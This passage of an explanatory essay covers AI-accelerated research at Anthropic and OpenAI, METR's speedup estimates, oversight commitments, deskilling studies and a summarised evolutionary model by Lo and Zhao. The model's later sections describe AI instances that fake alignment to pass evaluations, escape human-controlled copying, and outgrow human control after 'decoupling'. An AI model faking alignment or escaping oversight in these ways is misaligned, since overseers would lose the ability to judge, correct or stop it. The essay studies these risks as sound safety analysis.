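OpenAI could therefore hold back one group of models within a week, but most of the computing power went to its other models. In Harris's terms, the company changed the fitness of one lineage relative to the rest. To slow research overall, it would have to limit total computing power or reserve the freed-up part for other work, such as safety testing. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes Anthropic's view that computing power is among the inputs to AI research that outsiders can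 verify most easily.

Anthropic estimates that in one week in July, safety work received about 6 percent of the computing power the company used for AI research and development, and about 12 percent of the portion used by AI-driven research. Anthropic calls these estimates conservative and notes that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on computing power.

### AI agents that do safety research

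AI agents can also work on making other AI systems safer. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of Claude-powered agents the open alignment problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People may face the same problem when they have to train systems more capable than themselves. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings with one another.

Performance had a floor and a ceiling. The floor was how well the weak supervisor did on its own, and the ceiling was how well the strong model did after training on correct answers. The score was the share of the gap that a method closed:

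(performance − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap between the floor and the ceiling, while the agents closed 97 percent. If the floor were 60 percent and the ceiling 90, the researchers would reach 66.9 percent and the agents 89.1. The researchers worked for about a week. The agents worked for a total of 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing power, or $22.50 an hour. Two people working normal hours would put in about 80 hours in a week, so the agents had roughly ten times as long.

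Anthropic says the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size it sells. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, although the agents designed every experiment. The score depended on correct answers that people already had. People supervising a system on problems they couldn't solve themselves would have no such answers and could not calculate the ceiling.

The experiment is still an encouraging example of what people can safely delegate. The agents made proposals, while people kept control of the criterion for judging them and could check the results. If alignment researchers can put more of their problems in this form, AI agents could speed up safety research considerably. Deciding whether a score measures safety would remain much harder to automate.

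### How much faster is research going?

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, working the equivalent of two and a half full-time jobs. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they conducted about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but provided free access to its models.

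METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measurement was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI developed to compare models. Estimates of the speedup vary with the method.

| Estimate | Speed compared with before October 2025 |
|---|---|
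| METR's overall judgment | About 2×, with 1.3× or 3× also plausible |
| Anthropic's version of the index | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5× to 2.8×) |
| The same, with other choices in the analysis | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| The same, with models from all developers included | 1.4× |

METR offers two explanations for the last figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. The estimates also include unreleased models, so someone who looked only at the models on sale could have missed some of the speedup.

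METR's best guess is that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration, though it calls this very uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. If the company now makes two years' worth of progress in one, AI would account for roughly 0.8 of the extra year. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that most of the gain comes from AI assisting people, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon contribute more.

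Employees report much larger gains in their own work. In informal polls and interviews, those using the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. Part of the difference from METR's estimate may come from work that AI doesn't speed up. If AI makes a fraction *s* of the work *k* times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the overall speedup is

1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*).

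This is Amdahl's law, which engineers originally applied to computers. If AI makes half of the work 12 times as fast, the whole gets done about 1.8 times as fast. Even if that half took no time, the whole would get done only twice as fast. Earlier research by METR found that people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, so the figure of 12 may be much too high.

Researchers disagree about how much productivity gains speed up overall progress. In an earlier survey of 130 of its research staff, Anthropic found a median self-reported productivity gain of about 4 times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes the company's estimate that doubling the pace of progress this way would take roughly ten times the gain it had observed. The essay argues that it would be enough for researchers to simply work about 5 times as fast, and says another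 forecasting group's model implies a figure of about 8. These estimates differ so much that even perfect data on productivity would not settle how fast the company is progressing.

The eightfold increase in code can also be interpreted in different ways. METR's Thomas Kwa used it to estimate the effect on research, stressing that the assumptions were his own. In the discussion that followed, a commenter argued that if researchers spend half their time on work other than coding, and their code is useless without that work, faster coding could at most double their useful output of code. An eightfold increase therefore suggests either that AI is also speeding up the other work or that much of the new code contributes little to research.

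Whether the acceleration continues depends on how much each improvement contributes to the next. If each round of improvement makes AI systems 1.5 times as useful for research, but the next round is 1.2 times as hard, research speeds up by a factor of 1.25 per round. If those numbers are reversed, research slows to 0.8 times its previous speed each round. Even if AI has doubled the pace of research, the acceleration may not sustain itself.

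METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found no evidence of strong diminishing returns or of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next twelve months. METR therefore sees a significant risk of faster acceleration. But it changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as it received more information, and says it isn't confident in its current view. thezvi calculates that full recursive self-improvement could arrive in less than a year on a naive extrapolation, but acknowledges that the estimates might be wrong.

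Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a November 2026 test in which six models tried real tasks from Epoch's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which top its capabilities index. This is compatible with METR's finding, which concerns well-specified tasks, but it gives reason to doubt that a model with very high benchmark scores could run a research program.

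### Rules meant to keep people in charge

Companies have made several commitments about when they would slow down or let outsiders check their work. These commitments differ in what triggers them and how much discretion they leave to the company.

| Commitment | Trigger | Who decides | How binding it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research | Signs that AI is greatly speeding up research | Anthropic, with outside review | Anthropic wrote the policy and can revise it |
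| OpenAI's promise to slow or stop | A safety risk that OpenAI finds unacceptable | OpenAI | Voluntary, though OpenAI has acted on it |
| OpenAI's demand for evidence of alignment throughout training | Training a model | OpenAI | OpenAI's own standard |
| Evaluators embedded at Anthropic | None, since they would monitor the company continuously | Evaluators report and Anthropic acts | A public commitment |
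| A joint slowdown or pause | Other leading developers verifiably doing the same | Each developer | Anthropic "expects" that it would take part |

The dispute over Anthropic's threshold shows that the result of applying a rule can depend on who applies it. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February report on the risks of automated research and found that the report's evidence did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticized a staff survey for its small sample and wording, and said Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully.

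In its next report, in August, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled the pace, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The confidential version gave a central estimate of just below a twofold speedup, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one indicator, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

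In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the early warning threshold. In November, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a report on where the company stood in relation to its safety policy. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement.

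A threshold works badly if nobody can measure the quantity precisely. When the plausible range runs from 1.3 to 3, a company can argue either that it has crossed a cutoff near 2 or that it hasn't. The company could instead treat the threshold as crossed unless it had good evidence otherwise. OpenAI did something similar when it restricted Astra on preliminary evidence of dangerous cyber capabilities. This approach would sometimes slow research unnecessarily, but the company could no longer use uncertainty as a reason to go ahead.

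OpenAI says it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behavior at every stage of training, so it should be able to find a problem before release. But OpenAI decides what counts as enough evidence, and it loses time and money if a training run has to stop. The safeguard would be much stronger if an outside reviewer had the power to reject the evidence.

Embedded evaluators could reduce such conflicts of interest. Anthropic plans to invite evaluators from several organizations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor measurements such as the share of research that Claude leads. These tasks alone would not give them the power to stop a training run.

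METR's assessment was separate from this plan, but it shows what evaluators can achieve and where they may struggle. METR saw scores for unreleased models and drew its own conclusions, though Anthropic refused a few of its requests for data. METR then gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything confidential, and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could say only that evidence had been removed and whether its conclusions depended on it.

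McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would make the risks worse. This is a reasonable argument against publishing the details, but a weaker one against showing them to a government or a second evaluator under confidentiality. thezvi suggests that Congress should demand the full report.

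The evaluators also depend on the companies they examine. METR's *Featured Research* says METR accepts no payment for this work but that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and free use of their models. A company that disliked an assessment could refuse access next time. A law guaranteeing evaluators access could prevent this.

Some people at the companies have asked for rules that would apply to everyone. Mint Research's *Regulation and Frontier Governance* (2026) describes an open letter from July that asked the United States government to support an international effort to pace automated AI development. Its 1,134 signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory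 safety rules.

OpenAI also wants the law to require companies to publicly track their progress toward recursive self-improvement. But in September, President Donald Trump rejected new rules and dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax", Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. The chief executives of OpenAI and Nvidia, Sam Altman and Jensen Huang, argued that companies would pace development safely on their own.

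### Should companies hand over more?

OpenAI argues that automated research could make advanced AI cheaper, help solve alignment and produce defenses against dangerous AI systems. The same agents that speed up other research could work on safety, as Anthropic's did in April. Anthropic says that if one company stopped alone, the main effect would be to change which company led. It says it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers did so and everyone could verify it.

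OpenAI acknowledges that it doesn't know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, and that more capable systems can become harder to monitor. Anthropic warns that the rare misalignment in today's models could become more common and harder to understand as models build their successors. It also says that people may fail to build the tools needed to detect this. Faster research helps safety only if safety gets enough of the benefit. If every kind of research speeds up equally, safety researchers have more results but also less time before the next model.

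A company could compromise by automating most of its experiments while people still decide what the experiments are for, which results count as success and which models to build on.

Competition makes that division hard to maintain. By Amdahl's law, if people keep a tenth of the work and do it no faster than before, research can become at most ten times as fast. As a company automates the rest, it spends a larger share of its research time waiting for people to decide. A rival that handed over those decisions too could move ahead, at least until it made a mistake that people would have caught.

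## 2025 and 2026: how dependence between humans and AI systems shifts control

A company that hands decisions to AI systems can take those decisions back only if its staff can still make them well. It also has more control if the AI systems still need something from people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) applies similar reasoning to whole societies. It argues that people could gradually lose influence over the economy, government and other major institutions, even without a sudden breakthrough in AI or an openly hostile AI system.

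Institutions answer to people partly because they depend on them. Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army, and companies need them to do the work, so people can put pressure on both by refusing to cooperate. A government that gets 80 percent of its revenue from taxes on wages can't afford a long general strike. If AI takes over most jobs and that revenue comes instead from a few companies that own data centers, a strike does the government little harm, and it has a strong reason to do what those companies want. Citizens can still vote, but they have lost one way to defend that right.

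Nobody has to plan this, because each office or company may replace people to save money. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think that preventing AI systems from pursuing hostile goals might not be enough. They call for regulation, international coordination and research into how to strengthen people's influence.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose power. That assumption needs a defense, because AI development requires chip factories, power stations, investors and paying customers. If millions of people lost their incomes, they would buy less, and while they still could, they might elect a government that would shut down data centers. The objection is weaker if AI systems can run and repair their own infrastructure, or if companies and governments buy what households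 no longer can. Whether people keep control therefore depends partly on how long AI systems need people and whether people can still manage without AI.

### Losing skill by using AI

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied whether doctors who regularly used AI became worse at working without it. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centers introduced a tool that marks suspicious growths on the screen. From then on, the doctors had the tool only on randomly chosen days. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool was introduced and in the three months after.

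In colonoscopies without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before the AI tool arrived and 22.4 percent of 648 patients after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. When they had the tool, they found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients. A hospital that compared only its days with and without AI would conclude that the tool helped, and could easily miss that its doctors had done at least as well before the tool arrived.

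Other changes at the centers might explain some of the decline. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program in January 2022, which let the centers take more patients from their waiting lists, and their examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that the heavier workload may have contributed (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). The center with the highest starting rate also had the largest drop, and unusually high rates tend to fall back. The decline remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex. But the doctors found advanced adenomas, the growths most likely to become cancer, at about the same rate per examination as before.

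A Norwegian trial did not find the same loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had an AI tool, while they used it and after they stopped using it. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3 percent of patients before and 27.2 percent after. For less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9 to 39.5 percent while they had the tool and was 36.3 percent afterwards. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's final rate differed significantly from its starting rate.

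When researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days but the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. The tool also hadn't helped the experienced Norwegian doctors find more polyps, so they may never have relied on it much. The Norwegian results don't rule out a moderate loss, since the statistical interval includes a drop of about five points. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

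People may also fail to acquire a skill in the first place. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly assigned programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library with or without an AI assistant. According to Anthropic's account, those with the assistant took about 23 minutes instead of 25, which was not a significant saving, and averaged 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 percent for the others. The gap in scores was largest on debugging questions, which test whether someone can see that code is wrong and why.

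Engineers need debugging skills to supervise AI, and AI companies already struggle to review all the code their agents write. But the experiment covered one short task, so it doesn't show what happens to programmers who use AI for years, or whether they would catch up once they needed the library regularly.

The effect probably depends on how people use AI. In the logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved puzzles alone, then with AI help on request, then alone again. They asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse later without it. This comparison is weaker than Shen and Tamkin's, because people who found the puzzles hard may have been more likely to ask. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025.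 Users whose practice showed stronger signs of AI use generally improved more slowly, but this wasn't true of those on the rosters of elite contests.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) cautions that current evidence doesn't prove that AI is eroding learning at scale. Controlled experiments can measure learning, but only in small groups. Companies have data on the work millions of users do with AI, but not on what those users could do alone. A company could therefore see its output rise for years while its junior engineers failed to learn how to check it.

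### Helping people as insurance

AI systems may also depend on people, and *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* examines when that dependence makes helpful behavior spread. It is an unreviewed draft dated November 18, 2026. Lo and Zhao chose the model's parameters for illustration and stress that the real values are hard to estimate. They used ChatGPT and Claude to check and extend the model and to derive several of its results.

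The model divides an AI lineage into instances, each with enough computing power to run one copy of a standard model. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, lasting from a few months to a year. The main terms are these:

- The aligned share is the fraction of a lineage's instances that provide a service to people, such as public health work, at a cost *c* to their own copying. The rest are self-directed and put all their resources into making copies.
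- A shock is a failure that hits every instance of a lineage at once, such as a fault in their shared weights, a loss of power or a coordinated shutdown. It happens with probability *p* in each generation.
- Human restoration, *h*_H, is the number of successors an instance gains after a shock if people restore it. Autonomous restoration, *h*_A, is the number it leaves without their help.
- Targeting accuracy, *s*, is the probability that people restore an aligned instance. They restore a self-directed one with probability 1 − *s*, so at *s* = 0.5 they are making no distinction.

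Suppose a shock occurs once in 50 generations (*p* = 0.02) and helping people reduces an instance's growth by 10 percent (*c* = 0.10). People restore every aligned instance and no others, each restored instance leaves one successor, and instances can't restore themselves. The table shows four lineages through 49 normal generations and then a shock. Sizes are percentages of what a lineage that never helped would have reached just before the shock.

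| Aligned share | Size before the shock | Size after the shock |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 5% | 78% | 3.9% |
| 20% | 37% | 7.4% |
| 100% | 0.6% | 0.6% |

The lineage that never helps is the largest until the shock destroys it. The lineage in which every instance helps loses nothing in the shock, but it has taken the full growth penalty 49 times. The 20 percent lineage does best over the whole period, because it gives up only 2 percent of its growth in each normal generation and still has enough aligned instances for people to restore. Helping people works like insurance, with a small premium every year and a payout after a disaster. Lineages with the right amount of this insurance can become more common without any AI system understanding why.

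When people provide no rewards between shocks, the aligned share that selection favors is

*p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/(2*s* − 1) − (1 − *p*)(*h*_A/*h*_H)/(2*s* − 1),

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. The first term is the value of the insurance, which is higher when shocks are frequent and helping is cheap. The second subtracts the protection that self-directed instances get by mistake. The third subtracts the protection that a lineage can provide for itself.

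With the same *p* and *c*, the favored share is 0.20 if targeting is perfect, about 0.08 if it is 90 percent accurate, and zero if accuracy is below about 85.5 percent. The share also falls to zero once autonomous restoration reaches about a fifth of human restoration with perfect targeting, or about 6 percent of it with 90 percent accuracy. If people restored all AI systems alike, self-directed lineages would get the same protection, so the dependence that Butler thought would make machines kind to us isn't enough by itself.

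People can also reward aligned instances in normal times with data, hardware or money. At 90 percent accuracy, a reward worth 12.5 percent of an instance's normal growth would offset what it loses by helping, and selection would then favor lineages in which every instance helps. A 5 percent reward would raise the favored share of helping instances from about 8 to 21 percent. Customers already do this when they pay more for systems that serve them well. The version without rewards is therefore too pessimistic about benefits that customers notice, but may be realistic about benefits to people who aren't customers.

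Lo and Zhao count a coordinated shutdown as a shock. People could therefore make the insurance more valuable by retiring lineages more often and restoring only the instances that had served them well. If *p* rose to 0.05, the favored share at 90 percent accuracy would be about 38 percent. More frequent retirements would disrupt anyone who depended on the retired systems, and people would still need to know which instances had helped.

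The insurance also works less well if all the instances in a lineage behave alike. The main model assumes that they choose independently, so a fifth of them can help while the rest make copies. Google DeepMind's simulated conference, in which copies of one model behaved quite differently, suggests that some variety is realistic. In an appendix, Lo and Zhao consider the opposite extreme, where every instance takes the same action in each generation. Selection then favors either full alignment or none. In the running example, it favors full alignment only if people target with more than 99.4 percent accuracy.

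### How the incentive can disappear

A lineage could spend resources on its own recovery, for example through backups or spare servers. At 90 percent accuracy, and with the other numbers as before, one unit of resources spent on helping people yields eight units of restoration after a shock. If a unit spent on self-repair yields only seven, selection favors helping people and no self-repair, but if it yields nine, selection favors self-repair and no help for people. The share of resources that selection favors spending on people therefore drops straight to zero when self-repair starts to yield more. People who monitor only how helpful AI systems are might get no warning, so they should also monitor how well those systems can recover alone.

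AI systems can become less dependent on humans even if they don't get better at repairing themselves. Suppose people can restore only a fixed total amount of computing power after a shock. As the AI population grows, each instance gets less help. If autonomous restoration starts at 1 percent of human restoration per instance, the ratio reaches a fifth once the population has grown about 20-fold, and at that point even perfect targeting no longer favors alignment. If AI systems can keep growing without human help, the loss is permanent. Otherwise, shocks shrink the population again, each remaining instance gets more help, and alignment may return.

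This assumption fits hardware repair better than software repair. A technician can't replace two damaged servers at once, but a software patch can repair a million copies as easily as one. Elsewhere in the paper, Lo and Zhao assume help that works like the patch, so a larger AI population doesn't reduce how much each system receives.

People may also stop checking which AI systems are helpful, because checking takes effort and everyone benefits from the result. Lo and Zhao compare people who check with people who restore AI systems at random. If both groups benefit equally, selection eliminates those who check, because only they spend the effort. Checking can persist if it brings enough private benefit, but only once enough people already do it. In the running example, even if those who check never make a mistake, more than 71 percent of people have to check before selection favors any alignment.

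In the model, checking is an inherited trait that disappears because people who check have fewer descendants. People change their habits and laws much faster than inherited traits evolve. A government could require companies to inspect AI systems before restoring them and share the cost among all the companies that benefit. Free-riding is still a realistic problem for companies, since one that inspects carefully pays for the inspections while its competitors also benefit from a safer market. But countries have often solved such problems with taxes and regulation.

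### When some alignment is too little

Selection could favor some helpful behavior without favoring enough of it for people to survive. Lo and Zhao assume that the human population would grow without AI, that aligned instances speed up this growth, and that self-directed ones slow it down. The effect becomes stronger as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. If it can grow without limit, the aligned share that people need is

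harm / (harm + benefit),

where harm and benefit are the effects of one self-directed and one aligned instance.

If a self-directed instance does half as much harm as an aligned one does good, at least one third of instances must be aligned for the benefit to people to match the harm. In the running example, the aligned share is at most 20 percent. At that share, every 100 instances produce 20 units of benefit and 40 units of harm. If the AI population could also outgrow the human population without human help, the human population would eventually decline to zero.

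This result depends largely on the assumption that self-directed instances harm people. An instance could earn its resources by selling useful services and spend all its earnings on copying itself. The model counts such an instance as self-directed and includes no benefit to people from its services. The growing AI population might still compete with people for land and electricity, but the net effect on people could be good or bad. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that they specify these effects directly and do not derive them from a model of the economy.

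Complete dependence gives people some protection even when the aligned share is too low. If only people can restore AI systems, and fewer people can do less to restore them, every shock does more damage to AI as the human population declines. The AI population then shrinks and does less harm, which gives people a chance to recover. In one simulation, the human population declines severely but avoids extinction. AI collapses, people recover, and AI then begins to grow again.

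When AI systems can partly restore themselves, early luck can matter a great deal. A growing human population can provide more restoration, which favors more alignment and helps the population grow further. A declining population can provide less, and the same feedback speeds up its decline. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations that differed only in their shocks. In 52 percent, the aligned share rose above the required level within ten human generations, after which the human population kept growing. They illustrate the two outcomes with one run that had five shocks in the first human generation and another that had one. People did better in the run with five because the early failures slowed the growth of AI while people were still building up their ability to support it.

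Lo and Zhao also tested how sensitive their conclusion was to the parameters by drawing 400,000 combinations from ranges they considered illustrative. With no rewards and no autonomous restoration, the favored aligned share met the required level in only 2.4 percent of combinations. Together, more frequent shocks, more accurate targeting, a lower burden of helping and a lower required share raised this to 99.7 percent, but none of these changes alone raised it above 20.1 percent. A reward equal to 20 percent of normal growth alone raised it to 36.4 percent. These figures are not odds of human survival, since nobody knows how likely each combination is. They suggest that rewarding good behavior in normal times could be more useful than waiting for failures.

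### What heavy penalties select for

People currently have a more direct means of control than restoring systems after a failure, because they can refuse to deploy a system or can withhold its computing power. Lo and Zhao represent this as a penalty that reduces the copying of any instance that evaluators judge to be self-directed. They compare four types:

- Self-directed instances don't help people and accept the risk of a penalty.
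- Compliant instances help people, which costs 10 percent of their growth.
- Display instances are self-directed but spend 15 percent of their growth on appearing aligned, and always pass the evaluation.
- Escape instances spend 20 percent on copying themselves through channels that people don't control.

In Lo and Zhao's example, evaluators misjudge 10 percent of self-directed instances and 10 percent of compliant ones. A penalty of 0.3 means the instances that evaluators judge self-directed leave 30 percent fewer copies. The table shows how fast each type grows compared with a self-directed type that faces no penalty.

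| Penalty | Self-directed | Compliant | Display | Escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 0.3 | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 0.9 | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 |

Compliance grows fastest only if the penalty is between about 0.12 and 0.56. Below that range, helping people is a greater disadvantage than the penalty. Above it, the occasional wrongful penalty hurts compliant instances so much that instances do better by appearing aligned than by being aligned. A company that kept raising penalties in response to misbehavior could therefore produce a population that passed its tests without helping anyone. Deception also has an advantage in Harris's model when it brings a program more computing power, but here the punishment of honest systems is part of the cause.

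By the same formulas, if evaluators misjudged 5 percent of instances instead of 10, compliance would beat display and escape at any penalty. Raising the burden of display from 15 percent to 20 would have the same effect. But if the burden of appearing aligned fell below the 10 percent burden of being aligned, no penalty would favor compliance. Companies would therefore do better to spend money on more accurate evaluation and on tests that are hard to fake before they increase the penalties.

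For simplicity, Lo and Zhao give display instances a perfect record. In practice, evaluators catch some of them, so a heavy penalty would also make display less advantageous. The upper limit might then be higher than in the example, or might disappear.

### After decoupling

Once decoupling has ended human control over copying, no penalty holds back self-directed systems. The share of systems that are aligned then depends on whether people still restore and reward the ones that help them. If people were already doing this before decoupling, selection continues to favor some alignment. If they start later, aligned lineages first have to regain the share they lost.

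Suppose people restore all AI systems alike after decoupling, helping reduces an AI system's reproduction by 5 percent per AI generation, and 50 AI generations pass in one human generation. The ratio of fully aligned to self-directed instances falls to about 7.7 percent of its starting value by the end of that human generation. If the two types began in equal numbers, aligned instances would then make up about 7 percent of the total. If aligned instances began with a lead of 1,000 to 1, they would still lead by 77 to 1 after one human generation and about 6 to 1 after two, but would be outnumbered after three.

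Thorough control before decoupling can therefore delay the spread of self-directed types by making them rare. If people eliminate the self-directed type, selection alone can't bring it back, and the population moves toward the least aligned type that remains. A mutation could still produce a less aligned one. If the earlier penalties favored displaying alignment over having it, the population was never aligned, so the change might seem sudden even though no system had altered its behavior.

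The change can also be very slow. In three simulated cases where people kept directing restoration to aligned instances after decoupling, the aligned share averaged at least 87 percent over the first human generation, but the long-run shares were 48, 38 and 20 percent. Getting close to those levels took 12 to 45 human generations, or roughly 300 years at the fastest. Lo and Zhao give this slowness as a reason for caution about their results on how the human and AI populations change together, because those results generally assume that AI behavior adjusts immediately.

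The delay could give people time to improve the incentives, but it could also mislead them. A survey 25 years after decoupling might find that nearly all AI systems were helpful, and people might conclude that the arrangement was stable. In one of the three cases, the aligned share was falling toward 20 percent, below the one third that Lo and Zhao assumed was needed for human survival. A better survey would also measure which types were growing fastest.

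Three centuries may be far too long an estimate if AI systems design their successors. The simulations rely on selection among existing types, but in Lo and Zhao's earlier calculations, inherited learning and self-generated variants made adaptation many times faster. Alignment could erode much sooner if AI systems designed variants to copy faster, but it might not erode at all as long as they kept designing them to serve people.

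Lo and Zhao also assume that display fools the evaluators who decide on deployment but not the people who later decide which systems to restore. This is generous, because a system that could pass a company's official evaluation might well fool its customers too. After a shock, they would restore it along with the systems that had really helped them. Targeting would be less accurate, and in the running example a fall in accuracy from 100 to about 85 percent is enough to remove the incentive.

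### Keeping the ability to manage without AI

Penalties work only if people can judge AI systems and can afford to switch some of them off. In an appendix, Lo and Zhao connect this ability to people's dependence on AI. People in this model either keep the skills and equipment to manage without AI, which costs them a fraction *c* of their growth in normal times, or rely on AI. Only those who are independent come through a serious AI failure. If such a failure occurs with probability *p* in a human generation, the independent share that selection favors is

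*p* / *c*,

with a maximum of 1. This is the same formula as for an AI lineage with perfect targeting and no ability to restore itself. For people, independence is insurance against the failure of AI, while for the lineage, helping people is insurance against its own failure.

Lo and Zhao then assume that the strongest penalty people can impose is proportional to the share of people who stay independent. In their example, independence puts people at a 30 percent disadvantage, and helping people puts an AI instance at a 20 percent disadvantage. The maximum penalty is 0.5 if everyone is independent, and evaluators make no mistakes. Compliant AI systems outgrow self-directed ones only if the penalty is above 0.2, so more than 40 percent of people have to stay independent.

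Whether they do depends on how often AI fails. With 50 AI generations per human generation, selection favors complete independence if each AI generation has a 1 percent chance of serious failure. If the chance is 0.2 percent, selection favors an independent share of about 32 percent. The strongest penalty is then about 0.16, which is too weak. In this example, people lose control without deciding to give it up, because AI has become more reliable.

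Greater reliability could also weaken AI systems' incentive to help people. If the chance of a shock in the earlier example fell from 2 percent to 1 percent, the favored aligned share at 90 percent targeting accuracy would fall from about 8 percent to zero. The two probabilities measure different events, since a lineage can fail without causing society to fail, but better engineering would probably reduce both. People would then be less able to penalize self-directed systems, and the systems would gain less from helping people. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar effect when institutions stop needing people, though in Lo and Zhao's model the effect results from differences in growth, not from decisions by governments or companies.

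As with checking, people can choose how independent to remain instead of leaving it to selection. A hospital can require its doctors to do some examinations without AI, and an AI company can have engineers evaluate some models without using another model's analysis. Both measures would take time, and a competitor that skipped them would look more efficient until something went wrong. Lo and Zhao suggest that institutions may therefore need to keep people more independent than individual incentives would.

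The colonoscopy studies suggest how hard that could be. The Norwegian doctors' results suggest that people may keep or regain a skill once they stop using AI, at least if they learned it before using AI. But the Polish doctors were already working without AI on many days, and their detection rate still fell. If AI caused that decline, occasional unaided practice isn't enough. Hospitals would also have to measure unaided performance regularly and step in when it drops. But programmers who learn their trade with AI may have no earlier skill to recover.
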